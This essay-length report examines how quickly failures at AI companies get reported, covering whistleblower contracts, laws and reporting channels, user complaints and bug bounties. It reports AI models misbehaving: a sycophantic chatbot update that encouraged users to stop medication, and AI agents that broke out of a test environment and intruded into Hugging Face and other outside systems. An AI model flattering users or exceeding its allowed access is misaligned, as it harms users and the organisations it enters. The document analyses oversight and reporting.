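Even a reliable count of observers could mislead, because other differences between frauds may also affect how soon they come to light. A large fraud usually needs more people to carry it out, leaves more evidence and attracts more attention from investigators. Frauds with many observers might come to light sooner because they are larger, or later because the companies involved are better at intimidating their staff.

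The records of delay are also too coarse to show whether the first report comes later when there are more observers. In the basic model, the first report takes an average of 20 days with two observers and 39 days with fifty. In both cases it is almost certain to arrive within a year, so a study that recorded only whether someone reported in that time would not show the difference.

In a better test, the number of observers would change for a reason unrelated to the failure. For example, a company's switch to new software might reduce the number of people who see each test result from fifty to five. Researchers could compare how long problems went unreported before and after the change. They would also need an audit of all the results, like the fresh scrutiny of Andersen's clients, to find the problems that nobody reported.

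## Employees of AI companies

The SEC counts the tips it receives each year, but the evidence on AI companies is limited to a few dozen publicised cases, employee contracts and the texts of some new laws. From these we can roughly estimate what an employee stands to lose by reporting, and see which of those potential losses have shrunk since 2024.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years on its governance and safety teams. OpenAI asked him to promise never to criticise the company. He refused, although he expected to lose vested shares worth an estimated $1.7–2 million. According to AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, that was about 85% of his family's net worth.

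Suppose an employee is the only person who has noticed a failure, it will last another year unless she reports it, and reporting it would cost her $2 million in shares. Reporting is worthwhile for her only if ending the failure is worth at least about $5,500 a day to her. If she thinks she has a one in ten chance of losing the shares, the figure falls to about $550 a day.

OpenAI's exit agreements apparently stayed out of public view for about seven years, although many people knew about them. Since 2017, departing employees who refused to sign had apparently risked losing their shares. More than 500 people may have signed, and those who did also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. On 11 May 2024 Kokotajlo confirmed in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had refused to sign and had given up his shares. Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation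 in Vox. The next day, a week after the comment, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

The waiting game can explain such a long silence. Someone who had signed could lose most of her savings by speaking (a high *c*), but she lost little each day that the terms stayed secret (a low *w*). It may then take years for anyone to report, even with hundreds of observers.

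Kokotajlo, by contrast, had already refused to sign and thought he had lost his shares, so he had less to lose by saying so. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, and he wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention". He also wrote that he wanted to keep his right to criticise the company but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. People offered an exit agreement have to choose between the money and that right when they leave, perhaps long before they have anything specific to report, and most would probably take the money.

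OpenAI eventually let him keep the shares. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements threatened people's equity, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those terms. OpenAI dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard severance agreements that June.

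These changes made it much less costly for former employees to speak. But Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI gave way to press coverage, and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection at the time. Another company could still write the same terms into its contracts.

### Thirteen people sign a letter

Kokotajlo helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. According to AIWI's account, six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but this is what we would expect if people who could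 still lose their jobs risk more by giving their names.

Signing the letter anonymously was also fairly safe. The letter described general risks and restrictive contracts and didn't quote a document that only a few people had seen, so many employees could have signed it. An employee who reports a particular test result is easier to identify because far fewer colleagues could be the source.

A joint letter also removes some of the reasons to wait, because employees who have agreed to sign don't have to decide who goes first. Their colleagues can still decline to sign and leave the risk to others. The group also had help that a lone employee might not find. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented them for free, and three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

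Signing did not end the careers of most named signatories. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run research organisations, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic. They may have been unusually safe, because several employers wanted their skills and they revealed no specific secret. Others in the technology industry have fared worse. According to the San Francisco Public Press, former Meta employees who accused the company of misconduct faced years of unemployment and financial hardship. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested against a colleague's dismissal, said she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again.

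Some employees resign before they speak out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A company can't dismiss someone who has already left, but an employee who resigns generally gives up her unvested shares. Her departure also leaves one fewer person inside the company to notice the next failure.

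### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to the launch of a product she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She denies this. Sayidali and colleagues describe the case as part of a pattern of silencing, but also say that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

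The timing fits both accounts. A company that wanted to punish her could look for another reason to dismiss her, and someone who has raised a concern may also have done something that would justify dismissal. The public facts don't show which happened.

Colleagues considering a report must act on the same incomplete information. In the earlier example, an employee who put the probability of retaliation at 60% faced a cost of 40 units. If a case like this raises her estimate to 75%, her cost rises to 49 units, and the expected delay with five observers rises from 32 days to 39. This happens whether or not the dismissal was retaliation. So a company that dismisses someone for a good reason soon after they raised concerns can still discourage other reports, unless it can show its staff convincing evidence of that reason.

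### Twenty-two cases

AIWI keeps a public tracker of whistleblowing at AI and technology companies. At its last update, in March 2026, it listed 22 cases, selected from more than 70 for their connection to AI safety or the leading AI companies. The whistleblowers' identities are public in six cases, one of which combines Kokotajlo's refusal with the letter. The other 16 involve anonymous sources and date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six of these concern OpenAI and five concern xAI.

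Anonymous sources make up 73% of the tracker, while only 13% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers tried to stay anonymous. Much of this gap must come from Beri and Baker's focus on famous cases. The tracker shows that insiders at AI companies can get information out without giving their names, but not how many tried and were caught, or how many decided the risk was too great.

The whistleblowers in the six named cases fared very differently. Shane Jones warned in 2024 that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures, and he still works for Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski's dispute with Tesla over product safety began in 2021. He had won two cases by the time AIWI updated the tracker, but legal proceedings were continuing. AIWI lists a recall of two million vehicles among the outcomes of his case.

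In four of the six named cases, the whistleblower first raised the problem inside the company. AIWI found that all six cases had some effect on the company, but it counts closer public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect. Cases that have no effect are also less likely to become public. AIWI asked the whistleblowers, but not the companies, for comment, so the tracker is better evidence of what insiders have alleged than of what the companies did.

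AIWI alleges that OpenAI built a tool that uses internal emails and Slack messages to identify which employees had access to leaked information. In the earlier example, a tool that narrows the list of suspects from fifty to five raises the cost of an anonymous report from 4.7 units to 11.2, and one that narrows it to a single person removes the protection of anonymity. Employees who only suspect that their company has such a tool may be as reluctant to report as those who know it does.

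### What the laws cover

Most state whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so they offer little protection to an employee who reports a danger that is still legal. In a recent example given by Sayidali and colleagues, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned the government.

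The table compares two laws, a bill and an official reporting channel that could help such an employee.

| Measure | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Anonymity | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | State Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
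| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill in November 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress, certain people inside the company | No special provision | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | The AI Office accepts anonymous reports | Set by each country; the employer must justify a dismissal |
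| New York Attorney General's portal, opened in September 2026 | Workers who know of misconduct at AI companies | Unsafe or illegal conduct | State Attorney General | Confidential | None of its own; existing state law applies |

None of these measures pays an award. An insider at an AI company can earn one only if the failure also falls under another programme, for example because the company defrauded investors or the government. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the example of "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. The SEC has settled charges of this kind against two investment advisers.

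### California's narrow protection

SB 53 lowers the legal risk and the risk of dismissal for the employees it covers, because a company may not punish them for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. Critics object mainly that it covers too few people. Early drafts included contractors, board members and all employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments in early September 2025 restricted the protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They excluded thousands of other staff, as well as freelancers and temporary workers.

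Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended a narrower law. He said that if too many people were protected, some would use the protection unfairly against the companies, which also had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Wallmeier's experiment, in which immunity increased false complaints, partly supports his concern about misuse. But employees in that experiment could use a complaint to protect their own earnings, and SB 53 protects only people with reasonable cause to believe what they report. American laws on aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

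The restriction to catastrophic risk also discourages reports. The law requires a reasonable belief, not proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, exaggerated when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a danger would cause enough damage to qualify. But an employee may still struggle to judge whether a flaw could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or only a dozen, and she suffers the consequences if a court disagrees with her.

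Protecting only safety staff could still speed up reporting if it makes them the obvious ones to do it, but only for failures they see. A contractor who tests a model may be the only person who knows about a bad result, and SB 53 doesn't protect her.

A small safety team also makes the reporter easy to identify. AIWI says that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In the earlier example, an anonymous report costs 16 units when only three people could have made it, more than three times as much as when fifty could have. People on such a small team would depend heavily on the legal protection they are promised, because anonymity would give them little.

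The law also leaves employees with much of the financial risk. It protects salary and benefits, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but has no provision on companies taking back shares. It also can't make colleagues or future employers welcome someone who has reported a failure.

### The federal bill

Six US senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. Most importantly, it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. Federal employees have had this kind of protection for decades. The standard is easier to meet than California's, because a danger could qualify without threatening dozens of lives. As Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, an employee would have to act in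 good faith but would not have to prove a violation.

Besides dismissal, the bill before the US Congress would forbid an employer to threaten, harass or blacklist a whistleblower, and it would apply to the terms of her "post-employment" as well as her job. This could help someone whose former company tells others not to hire her, but it would help less if other companies quietly avoid her, since she would struggle to find out why they had turned her down.

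The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the text from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, would let an employee bring a complaint to the Secretary of Labor and later go to federal court. She would have six years to make a claim, and her employer could not force her into private arbitration. If she won, she could get her job back, with double back pay and compensation for other losses.

Double back pay may be much less than a fired employee lost. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year, loses $2 million in unvested shares and finds an equally good job after a year. Double back pay comes to $600,000, less than a third of the value of the shares. She would recover the shares' value only if the court restored them or counted them among her other losses. She might also wait years for the money.

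The bill would protect reports to the government and inside the company, but not to the press or the public, so it probably would not have covered Kokotajlo's comment on LessWrong. AIWI proposes protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. It also proposes barring companies from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports, and letting whistleblowers obtain a court order once there is reasonable cause to believe that their employer has retaliated. Such an order could keep an employee in her job, with her shares still vesting, during the case. For employees paid largely in shares, that might lower *c* more than a larger payment when it ends.

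The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act argue that the present rules keep people quiet. A statement from Senator Chris Coons's office (2025) says that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from approaching the government. Even so, Grassley said in *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, which his office published, that AI whistleblowers had come to him.

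Congress has been slow to act on the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to speed up the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. If the bill to protect employees who report doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They come from both parties, so it could still pass under the new majority. Until it becomes law, it protects no one. It may even delay some reports, because an employee who expects better protection in a few months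 has a reason to wait, just as she might wait for her shares to vest.

### Europe and New York

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors and former workers. If a company dismisses someone after they make a report, the company has to show that it had another reason. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, this rule would help the employee win by making it harder for the company to rely on a pretext.

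The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has had an online reporting tool since November 2025. A person can use it anonymously and still receive and answer questions, which reduces one of the main drawbacks of anonymity.

European law still covers only reports about breaches of the law, so it leaves out dangers that the AI Act does not address. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but the directive probably gives her little protection against an American employer. For her, the main benefit of the reporting tool is that her employer may never find out that she made the report.

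New York also offers a confidential channel. In September 2026 the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a new portal. The portal makes it easier to find the right official and less likely that an employer learns the reporter's name. It doesn't add new protection if the name gets out. But New York's existing law already protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the report doesn't identify a violation.

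Attorney General James can already act under state data-security law and the federal law against hacking, according to a summary on Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms. From January 2027 she will also be able to enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. Employees who know that she can act on their reports have less reason to fear that they would take the risk of reporting and achieve nothing.

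The summary advises companies to check that employees have effective ways to raise concerns internally before turning to the state. This resembles Iwasaki's result that a believable threat to go to a regulator can make internal reporting more useful. Here employees receive no award, and the threat comes from their easier access to the regulator.

### What the companies promise

In January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. OpenAI also has a hotline that takes anonymous reports at any hour.

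These promises reduce the risk employees expect from reporting only if employees believe them. AIWI's preliminary review of OpenAI's policy found that the protection against retaliation might be voluntary, in which case an employee could not enforce it in court. The policy also didn't make clear whether the people who handle reports are independent of the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives, which an employee with a complaint about an executive would want to know before calling the hotline.

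The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, rates companies on whether they say publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent reports about safety. In the January 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google scored 7 each. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection, so its contracts may or may not restrict such reports. An employee who can't tell whether they do may have to pay a lawyer to find out, and Morath's model suggests that some would rather not know.

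A clear statement of this kind costs a company almost nothing and removes much of the legal risk. It does not stop a manager from withholding interesting work from the employee, or colleagues from losing trust in her. Neither the policies nor the scores show how many employees know about the internal channels or would use them. Only a staff survey could establish that, and the employees who distrust their employer most may be the least willing to answer.

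Employees also need someone to report to who will act. According to a *New York Times* article of 29 September 2026, summarised by Lau and colleagues, OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives set the warnings aside to keep releases on schedule. If that is right, the delay in acting came after employees had already taken the risk of speaking up, so protection from retaliation would not have shortened it.

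An employee may do better to report a failure to a regulator than to her own company if the company often ignores warnings. Suppose that an internal report costs her 10 units and an external one costs 40, and that the regulator always acts. If managers act on one internal report in five, she needs to make five on average before they act, at a total cost of 50 units, so she does better to go to the regulator. If managers act on half of the reports, the internal route costs her 20 units on average, which is less than the cost of an external report.

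## Users, outside researchers and affected organisations

Only a few employees may know about a hidden test result, but millions of people outside the company may run into a model's faults once it is released. A user risks little by complaining, but she also gains little, because she can switch to another product and her complaint alone probably won't change anything. With so many users, somebody usually complains soon, but recognising that the complaint matters is harder.

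Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and in an ordinary week 100 of them complain that it encouraged them to do something dangerous. Most of these complaints are about isolated mistakes or misunderstandings. A new version then encourages another 2,500 people a week to do something dangerous. If 2% of those people complain, the weekly total rises to 150. Chance alone seldom moves the usual total by more than about 20, so the company should notice. If only 0.2% complain, the total rises to 105, which looks like an ordinary week.

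Free-riding among users is therefore harmful because it leaves the recipient with too few reports to see the pattern. As with a corroboration threshold, one report is not enough, but here the recipient may need dozens, and a user has almost no chance of filing the one that makes the difference.

### The flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

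According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week. OpenAI was also watching its own internal signals, so we can't tell how much time the public complaints saved.

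This fault was unusually easy to report. It seemed to affect everyone, so people who posted about it soon found others with the same experience. The chatbot's replies were often funny or shocking, and a good screenshot could win attention for the person who posted it. For these users the cost of reporting, *c*, was close to zero or even negative, so they had no reason to wait for someone else to post. Likes and reposts on X then showed how many people agreed. OpenAI could also fix the fault simply by going back to the old model.

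Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because its formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also believes that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it used in training probably made the flattery worse, since users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. A company can therefore collect a lot of user feedback and still miss a fault that users like.

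At about the same time, a less visible problem emerged on Reddit, where people described relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT, in many cases over several weeks. Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI had not published a post specifically about this problem. It was harder to fix than the flattery, because going back to an earlier model would not have solved it. They also suggest that long personal stories on Reddit were less persuasive than thousands of similar posts on X. People with delusions are unlikely to report them, so reporting is left to their families, who may not have seen the conversations.

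### Combining individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose what they call aggregated individual reporting, which lets anyone affected by one particular AI system submit a report about it at any time. This approach doesn't depend on a complaint going viral. For ChatGPT, a user might send the transcript of a conversation with a note about what went wrong, while the user's partner might describe a change over two weeks. A report can also include the date, the person's age or sex, and how serious the problem seems.

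Whoever runs the system then looks for patterns as the reports come in. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a method for detecting one such pattern, a group that suffers more harm than others. The method compares the group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If a group makes up 10% of users but files 30% of the reports, it is over-represented by a factor of three.

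With only a few reports, such a gap could easily be due to chance, and checking again after every new report creates more opportunities for a false alarm. One of their tests deals with this by treating the reports as a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the test checks whether it files more than 20% of the reports, twice its share. A gambler starts with $1 and bets each time that the next report will come from the group. At one possible stake, a report from the group multiplies her money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files exactly 20% of the reports, she breaks even on average.

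If the group files half of the reports, the gambler's money typically grows by about 12% per report and reaches $290 after about 49 reports. If her bets are no better than fair, she has at most a 1 in 290 chance of reaching that sum, however long she plays. An administrator who watches 29 groups and raises an alarm at $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

An alarm means that a group is over-represented among the reports, which may only mean that its members complain more readily. Let *β* be the factor by which the group is over-represented, and *b* the most by which its rate of reports per case of harm could exceed the average. Then:

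Group's risk of harm compared with the average ≥ β/b

If a group files 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict, and its members are at most 25% more likely than average to report a given failure, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and on how over-represented a group had to be. With the reports in the order they actually arrived, the tests would have flagged these men between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Studies confirmed only later that young men were the group most at risk. But somebody had to suspect myocarditis before the tests could be used, and doctors had already noticed it in individual patients.

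In a second trial, they simulated complaints from people whom three large lenders had refused a mortgage. When applicants with weak finances were the most likely to complain, at one setting the fastest test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had a true risk only 5% above the average. Slower tests were more accurate, but some needed thousands of reports. The method would also miss a fault that harmed every group equally, as the flattering update seems to have done. To detect such a fault, the administrator would have to compare the total number of reports with the usual number.

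The last step is to decide in advance which results will lead to action. A company might restore an earlier model, a hospital might tell its staff to stop using a tool for certain patients, and an outside group might start a lawsuit. Two American systems show why this matters. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which supplied the myocarditis reports, is designed to find side effects that occur unusually often, which officials then investigate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends across these complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no case in which the complaints taken together had led to enforcement or a new law.

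What happens to a report also depends on who runs the reporting system. An AI company can check a complaint against its own records and fix the fault, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside organisation can publish the results but can't change the model, and it may run out of money. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching and found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

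A company can also search for patterns without waiting for anyone to complain. Anthropic's Clio groups large batches of conversations by topic, which can reveal unexpected uses. This avoids free-riding, but the company makes the discovery and decides whether to disclose it.

### Where the public can report

As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that combined reports in this way. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what happened. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to offer users such a channel. In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act allows people to complain to the national authorities that enforce the Act.

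California has opened the public channel that SB 53 requires. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Cal OES has not yet published how many reports it has received. The law, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests and requires an anonymised annual summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

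That summary may still not show how often the public reports incidents, because it has to cover only incidents the office has reviewed, and the office doesn't have to review the public's reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law. If officials read the public's reports only when a developer has reported the same incident, they will rarely learn anything new from them.

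The definition of a critical safety incident is another obstacle. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If that attack doesn't qualify, few of the faults users encounter will. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past third parties' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would help companies notice such incidents sooner, but would not by itself make them report sooner.

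Anyone can also submit an incident to an independent database. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, counted 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in the AI Incident Database in September 2023. A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. By June 2025 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,075. These figures are of little use for measuring how soon people report, because the "reports" are mostly news articles. A failure usually enters the database after a journalist has written about it, and failures that everybody has kept quiet about are missing.

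### Designs for a national system

By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted rules requiring reports of incidents with general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to California's. Dixon and Frase argue that a national system should combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and reports from the public, because each kind misses incidents that the others would catch.

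Evidence from aviation supports using several reporting channels. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the database of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added information to another 7% that someone else had already reported. An observer can therefore be useful even after someone else has reported, a benefit that the basic waiting game leaves out.

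Aviation also offers a way to make reporting less risky. The FAA can punish pilots and airlines, so it has NASA run its best-known voluntary reporting system. NASA cannot punish them and can keep a reporter's identity secret. Wei and Heim conclude that one system can rarely both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold people responsible for them, because the threat of a penalty discourages reporting. This suggests that AI needs at least two channels, one for engineers who want to describe a near miss safely and another for people who want a regulator to act.

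The authorities running a national system would also have to decide when minor reports, taken together, call for action. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that authorities set a threshold for each type of incident, much as health officials track a disease, and increase oversight when a type crosses its threshold. Minor incidents may precede a serious one, so such a system could give a warning before anyone has seen a serious failure.

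### Outside researchers

Outside researchers, unlike ordinary users, go looking for faults, so they take on the work of searching as well as the risk of reporting what they find. A researcher usually breaks a chatbot's terms of service just by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it, and the company might also accuse her of breaking the US law against hacking. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to research on a model's harmful answers than to research on security holes.

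Longpre and colleagues described how companies had suspended researchers' accounts, and they propose two kinds of safe harbour. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In a technical one, it also promises not to close their accounts for this work, and an independent body vets researchers or hears appeals. A legal promise alone may not help much, because a company can end a research project by closing an account.

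Researchers have a reason to hurry that employees usually lack, because the first to publish a flaw gets the credit. Two academics who have found the same flaw are therefore more likely to race to publish it than to wait for each other.

Some companies also pay for reports of flaws. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its top payment for exceptional security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000. That programme did not cover ways to make a model produce harmful text, but in a separate 2025 contest OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that got past the model's safeguards on ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in May 2025. Companies choose which flaws to pay for and often change the terms.

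A bounty can also delay public disclosure. Participants in OpenAI's contest had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company would learn of a flaw sooner, but a researcher who thought its response inadequate would have given up the right to say so publicly.

### When more searchers find less

*Crowdsearch* (2023), by Hans Gersbach, Akaki Mamageishvili and Fikri Pitsuwan, shows that a company that invites more people to search for a flaw can lower the chance that anyone finds it. In the paper's model, people differ in how good they are at searching and decide whether searching is worth the effort.

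A simpler version with identical searchers shows one way this can happen. Suppose a flaw exists, and a search takes 10 units of effort and has a 50% chance of finding it. One person who finds the flaw, chosen at random if there are several, receives a prize worth 40 units. Nobody knows who else is searching.

| People invited | Chance that each one searches | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
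|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 91% | 91% |
| 50 | 6% | 81% |

With up to three people, the prize is worth competing for even if everyone searches. In larger groups it isn't, so each person searches only some of the time. In a group of fifty, about three people search on average, but sometimes nobody does, or six people duplicate one another's work.

The chance settles near 80% as the crowd grows further. The company can raise it by offering a larger prize or reducing the cost of a search. With fifty people, doubling the prize from 40 units to 80 raises the chance from 81% to 98%, and halving the cost of a search has the same effect. If half of that cost is the risk of a lawsuit or a closed account, a credible safe harbour would raise the chance as much as doubling the prize, at little expense to the company.

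The searchers in this model hold back because they expect somebody else to find the flaw first. This isn't free-riding in the usual sense, since they gain nothing if somebody else finds it. If they also cared about safety, they would have a second reason to leave the search to others, and the chance of finding the flaw could be even lower.

### When AI agents entered outside systems

Sometimes the first outsider to notice a failure is an organisation the AI has harmed. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) entered several systems that did not belong to the agents' developers.

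| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Affected organisation learned | Published | Who spoke publicly first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | From its own detection | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | In tests dating back to April | Not stated | Not stated | 30 July | Anthropic |
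| An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Not stated | 10 September | Not stated | Not stated |

In the first case, Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face told the public three days after the attack ended, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The Australian government learned about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. Anthropic's disclosure, which Anadolu Agency reported, came at least about three months after the earliest test involved.

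These delays measure something different from the 20 or 40 days in the waiting game, which starts when the observers know about the failure. The 84 days in the Medicare case began when the agent entered the portal. The developer may have noticed on the first day and said nothing for twelve weeks, which would be a delay in reporting, or noticed in September and told the government within hours, which would be a delay in noticing.

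Also, most of the delays were by companies. A company that discovers what its agent has done may wait to report it while its engineers work out what happened and its lawyers assess the risk of a lawsuit. This isn't free-riding, because the company would wait even if it were certain that nobody else would report. Employees may have been waiting for one another to report, but the dates don't show how many of them knew, or when.

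Hugging Face behaved as the model predicts for a lone observer. The attack was on its own systems, so it had a lot to lose from silence, and it couldn't expect OpenAI to speak first. But a company with customers to warn might have acted just as fast however many others had seen the attack, so this case doesn't test the prediction either.

A developer may have a reason to disclose an intrusion quickly if it expects the victim to publish, because it can't keep the incident secret and will look worse if it speaks second. A similar concern may have influenced Anthropic, which published nine days after OpenAI, although it may simply have finished its own checks by then. The developer faces no such pressure from a victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion.

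A researcher testing the waiting game on incidents like these would need to know when each employee learned of the intrusion, whom they told and who else they thought knew. The researcher would also need data on incidents that no company or victim has disclosed, which probably had the longest delays.
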